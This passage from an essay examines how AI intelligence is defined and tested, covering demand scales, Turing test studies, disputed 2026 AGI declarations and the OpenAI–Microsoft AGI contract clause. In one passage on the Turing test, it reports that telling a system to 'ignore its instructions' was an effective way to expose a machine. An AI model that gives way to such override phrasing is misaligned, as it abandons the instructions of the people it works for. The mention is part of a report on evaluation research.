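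Prunty and colleagues wrote 18 scales of their own for use in workplaces and had two AI models rate the items. Their ratings differed so much for attention and for remembering to do things later that the researchers dropped both scales. They then merged the other 16 into eight, because items that demanded one ability usually demanded several others. This is a problem for any profile of abilities, because if almost every item that needs planning also needs reasoning, we can't tell from the results which of the two a model lacks. Zhou and colleagues also found high correlations between some of their scales, and recommend adding items that demand only a few abilities.

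Both of these papers share authors with the original. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, come from a different group and use a different method, but they also predict success from the features of a task. They work with AI agents that write software, and give separate abilities to the language model (m) and to the harness around it (s):

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_m + \theta_s - \beta)}}$$

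Here the θs are the two abilities and β is the difficulty of the task, which Ge and colleagues estimate from materials such as the problem description, the existing code and a correct solution. On all four benchmarks they tried, the method predicted results on new tasks better than assuming that each agent would succeed at its usual rate. It can also predict how a known model will do in a known harness when nobody has tried the two together. Its use outside benchmarks is limited because it requires a correct solution, which someone with a new problem rarely has.

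Demand scales offer a partial answer to Goodman's riddle. A set of ability levels predicts success or failure on any item somebody can rate, whereas a label such as "can reason about law" doesn't specify which untested tasks it covers. The prediction can be proved wrong, which is an advantage over a vague label. But the scales cover only the demands their designers thought to include. If a model's success depends on something else, such as having all the information at the start, two items with identical ratings could have very different results.

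The Ontario law firm could have its 400 requests rated cheaply and learn which ones were likely to cause trouble. It would still need to run its own trial, because the scales describe text questions that a model answers alone. They don't rate whether the firm's database contains the right case, or whether a busy lawyer would notice that it was missing.

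## When does changing the tests refine the definition?

Testers usually replace a benchmark when they find that it has missed something important. Replacing it can improve a definition of intelligence, but it can also be a way to avoid ever admitting that a machine is intelligent. The two look the same to an observer, because in both cases someone proposes a task as a mark of intelligence, a machine does it, and people stop thinking that the task matters.

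Chess is the best-known example. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* recounts that chess was a stand-in for thinking for decades, but became much less important in debates about intelligence after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that whenever machines gain an ability once thought uniquely human, we dismiss it as mechanical and redefine "real intelligence" to exclude it.

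The Turing test has had a similar fate, and there is a detailed record of what happened when machines began to pass it.

### Passing the Turing test

*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) started with a simplified version of the test, in which an interrogator talks to one partner and decides whether it is human. The best GPT-4 setup passed in 49.7 per cent of games, and people passed in 66 per cent. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reported a controlled experiment in which GPT-4 passed 54 per cent of the time and people 67 per cent.

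Turing's own version is probably harder for a machine, because the interrogator can compare it directly with a person. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) used this version with 126 undergraduates and 158 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. Each interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and an AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which was the person. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median of only eight messages per game.

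Some models received only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, plus background such as recent news. Others also received a persona, a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, usually writes fewer than five words, never ends a sentence with a full stop and doesn't pretend to know much. Software delayed each reply by about 0.3 seconds per character to imitate typing.

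| System | Students chose it as the human | Prolific workers chose it | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

If interrogators couldn't tell a machine from a person, they would pick the machine as the person about half the time. They picked GPT-4.5 with the persona much more often than that, so they must have noticed some difference but usually mistook the machine for the person. ELIZA's low score shows that they weren't just guessing.

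Whether a model passes also depends on the pass mark. Interrogators correctly identified GPT-4.5 without the persona 64 per cent of the time. Even this version fulfilled Turing's forecast that interrogators would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time, although students could tell it from a person much better than chance.

Interrogators rarely asked the sort of questions Turing had in mind. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. The most effective strategies were saying something strange and telling the system to ignore its instructions, but few people tried either. One of the more reliable reasons for judging a witness human was that it didn't know something. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test fundamentally measures likeness to humans, and that intelligence is no longer enough to pass it.

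Jones and Bergen don't think the models passed by simple tricks alone, because each one had to seem more human than a real person. This argument is weaker if interrogators judge mainly by style, because a machine with a carefully chosen style can then beat a person who is typing normally. Someone who writes four words at a time also reveals little in eight messages. A longer test with expert interrogators and a reward for correct judgments would be more convincing, and they suggest trying all three.

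### Moved goalposts or new evidence?

Scientific American writer Deni Ellis Béchard reports that GPT-4.5's success barely made the news. A friend told him that people in 1995 would have considered today's AI humanlike, and perhaps superhuman. On this reading, critics raise the standard whenever a machine meets it, and no achievement could satisfy them.

On the other reading, we learn something about a task each time a machine succeeds at it. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue beat the world champion but could do nothing else, so chess was a worse sign of intelligence than it had seemed, and it would have been strange to keep using it as one. People in 1995 might likewise have assumed that a machine able to chat about anything could also remember the conversation a week later,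 because every healthy person they had talked to could.

Whether someone has moved the goalposts therefore depends on what they said the task was for. Someone who said that playing chess well *is* intelligence, and took it back when Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, changed the definition to avoid its consequences. But if they had said only that chess was a good sign of other abilities, they could reasonably change their mind on learning that it wasn't. Most people never made clear which they meant.

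The second reading can also become an excuse. If a task needs no intelligence just because a machine can do it, no machine could ever be intelligent. The critic has to point to something specific that the machine lacks, as Deep Blue lacked the ability to do anything but play chess.

People can also lower the standard for intelligence. Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that people in AI used to respond to each advance by redrawing the boundary between machines and humans to keep them apart, whereas the leading companies now try to erase it.

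### The declarations of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived." This was his second such announcement of the year, and the first time he had cited the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

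Neither man named a definition, a test or a pass mark. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to Huang that he had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Brockman had pointed out on the day of the release that ARC-AGI-3 was saturated, meaning that top scores were too close to the maximum to separate systems. But Information Age reports that ARC Prize itself did not claim AGI.

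The AGI Society, a research group, tried to supply the missing tests in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), which compares Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. The table below covers six of these tests and adds evidence from other sources.

| Test | What a machine must do | Evidence about Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation game | Converse like a person | Only from earlier GPT models, one of which passed |
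| Lovelace Test | Create something its designers can't account for | Only from earlier GPT models |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out unfamiliar games | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| Employment test | Do the jobs people ordinarily do | Not met: 20.8% on the Remote Labor Index |
| Coffee test | Make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen | Never run |
| Marcus-Brundage tasks | Complete at least eight of ten | None that Marcus knew of |

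The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed the employment test, which measures progress by the share of ordinary human jobs that machines can do. The Remote Labor Index covers only freelance work, but a system that fails about four fifths of the index's projects is not ready for most jobs.

The coffee test comes from Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple. Astra would need a robot to attempt it, and the AGI Society's list of areas in which people had tested the model does not include robotics. Anyone who thinks intelligence doesn't need a body will not count this gap against Astra.

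The Lovelace Test, which a machine passes if its designers can't account for its output, is hard to apply to language models. Engineers can't explain in detail how these models produce even an ordinary sentence, so either almost everything the models write passes or "account for" needs a stricter meaning. Because the result depends on what the designers understand, the test may measure their ignorance as much as the machine's creativity.

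At the end of 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, agreed on the ten tasks for a bet. The tasks include answering questions about a new film, writing more than 10,000 lines of code without a bug, writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel. *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes a September 2026 post in which Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them.

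At least one of the tasks was getting close to being solved. It requires a system to turn proofs written for mathematicians into a form that a computer can check. That month, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra converted it into checkable form. One proof doesn't show that Astra could do this for every proof in the literature, as the task requires, but it is a very hard example.

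The AGI Society notes that abilities spread across several systems don't all belong to Astra. That is right about Astra, but most output-based definitions don't specify what counts as one system. If one model finds proofs and another checks them, a company could join the two with a little software and call the result a single system.

We can't conclude much from Astra's other scores either. They range from 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench to 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, and nobody had agreed beforehand what score on either would count as general intelligence.

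### Why disagreement can grow as systems improve

Better systems can make the argument harder to settle. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has explained why by comparing progress in AI with driving towards a region that has no exact border. On a trip from Paris to the Alps, everyone in the car agrees at first that they haven't arrived. In the foothills, the passengers can all see the same hills but disagree about whether they have arrived. One thinks the Alps began ten minutes ago, and another is waiting for snow.

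Suppose 100 people each set a different standard for how capable an AGI must be. When a system meets only five of their standards, two people chosen at random have about a 10 per cent chance of disagreeing about whether it is an AGI. The chance rises to about 50 per cent when the system meets 50 of the standards, and falls back to about 10 per cent when it meets 95. A sharp dispute may therefore just mean that systems have reached the range where people's standards differ.

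This assumes that all the standards measure progress toward the same goal, but the researchers Musser interviewed in September seem to have different goals in mind. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, holds that generality has nothing to do with level of ability, and that AGI arrived when models mastered language. Joscha Bach, who helped popularise the idea of AGI, thinks a truly intelligent system would read far less than a person and learn much better. Ben Goertzel, another pioneer, had been using Astra and found that it did only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark.

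A model with better scores might eventually satisfy Goertzel, but it would not satisfy Bach if the improvement came from training on even more text. Agüera y Arcas was satisfied years ago. Their disagreement could therefore continue however much the scores improve.

### When a contract depends on the definition

People can leave the limits of a definition vague in conversation, but not when money depends on them. In 2019, OpenAI and Microsoft tried to define AGI in a contract. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), which reports on exhibits from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, they defined it by performance at economically valuable work, in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter.

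Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI built such a system. OpenAI therefore had a reason to announce AGI early and Microsoft had a reason to deny it. The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* asks how anyone could check whether a system meets the definition if companies have not yet put it to work, or if legal or ethical concerns keep them from using it.

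Willison cites press reports that the two companies later agreed, in 2023, to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This definition was easier to apply because it replaced a judgment about what the system could do with a profit figure, which is easier to measure. But a company could reach $100 billion by selling advertisements next to a mediocre chatbot, while a brilliant system that it gave away would never qualify.

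It didn't end the dispute. Slashdot's *What is AGI?* summarises 2025 reports that OpenAI's executives believed they were close to declaring AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called such self-declared milestones "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

In October 2025 the companies agreed instead that a panel of independent experts would verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). The panel's decision would end revenue sharing, and could end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods before 2030. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 either way, so less depended on the definition than before. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* complained that nobody knew who would sit on the panel or what criteria they would use. A panel can settle what the companies owe each other, but without criteria its members would have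 to define AGI themselves.

In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison reads as the end of the AGI clause. The change replaced the definition of AGI with fixed dates. Five months later, OpenAI's president said that he thought AGI was here, and what he meant by that would have mattered to Microsoft if the clause had survived.

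### Why a fixed list will not do

Murty, Paradise and Sharma (2023) argue in *Pseudointelligence* that no fixed sequence of questions can guarantee that a system is intelligent, even if fixing the questions protects against moving goalposts. They borrow an idea from cryptography. A coin toss is random enough for someone watching with the naked eye, but not for someone with sensors and a computer fast enough to predict how the coin will land. Similarly, they argue, a claim that a model has an ability means little until we know who tested it and how.

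They define how well an evaluator e can tell a model g from a genuine ability μ as:

$$\text{dist}_e(g,\mu) = \left|\Pr[e \text{ accepts } g] - \Pr[e \text{ accepts } \mu]\right|$$

Suppose an evaluator with a fixed list of legal questions accepts a real lawyer 95 per cent of the time and a model 93 per cent, a difference of 2 percentage points. A second evaluator bases each question on the last answer and presses on anything vague. He also accepts the lawyer 95 per cent of the time, but the model only 60 per cent. The difference is now 35 points, though the model hasn't changed. Among Jones and Bergen's interrogators, those who tried to override the system's instructions likewise caught more machines than those who asked about the weather.

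Murty and colleagues conclude that testers need more resources as developers put more into their models. They also warn that a model's evaluation of itself can't support a claim about its intelligence. They offer a framework rather than a proof, and leave it to others to work out how much testing is enough. But their conclusion about fixed lists of tests is sound, because a lookup table can store the answers to any such list.

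Their slogan that intelligence is "in the eye of the evaluator" is stronger than their argument supports. The second evaluator discovered a weakness the model already had, and this changed only how much anyone could justifiably claim about the model.

### What makes a revision a good one?

If tests of intelligence have to change, we need a way to decide which changes to accept. Chang describes how physicists changed their thermometers many times and ended up with a better concept of temperature. Three conditions help to distinguish changes of that kind from changing the standard just because a system has met it.

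A good revision is announced before the result it will judge. Anyone who chooses a test afterwards can nearly always find one that gives the answer they want. Take a strong system that has an 80 per cent chance of passing each of ten independent tests. The chance that it fails at least one is:

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

A critic can then claim that the failed test is the one that matters. An enthusiast whose weak system has only a 20 per cent chance of passing each test has the same 89 per cent chance of finding at least one pass to cite.

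The revision should also have a reason other than that a machine passed. For example, someone can check the claim that the old test allowed memorised answers. Finally, the new test should lead us to expect some result that the old one didn't, so that we can find out whether the change was an improvement. The philosopher Imre Lakatos judged changes to scientific theories in much this way, and thought little of those that only explained away a failure.

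ARC-AGI-3 does well by these standards. ARC Prize released the first sample games in July 2025, before any AI had matched the average person on the previous version and more than a year before Astra. It changed the test because the old puzzles involved no exploring. It also predicted that AI would still need more actions than people, and later reported that Astra's results had proved this wrong. The mistake counts in the revision's favour because it taught people something about AI that they could not have learned from the old puzzles.

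Marcus's use of the ten tasks from his bet with Brundage is a harder case. Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts because he helped write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, but turned to the bet when Huang made his announcement. Forrester also says that some of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence.

The charge is partly unfair. Marcus and Brundage had published the ten tasks, with a pass mark of eight, almost two years before Astra and about ten months before the definition appeared. They also had good reason to choose such different tasks, since a single trick is unlikely to pass eight of them. But hardly anyone could win a Pulitzer or make a Nobel-winning discovery, let alone both, so failing those tasks is weak evidence that a machine lacks the breadth of an ordinary educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues' test is much better suited to measuring that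 breadth, but they have published no score for Astra.

The bet is also vague about what should follow if a machine succeeds. Marcus and Brundage said that eight passes would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI, but that is a decision about what to call the machine. They could turn it into a prediction by naming work outside the ten tasks that a machine with eight passes should be able to do and a machine with three should not.
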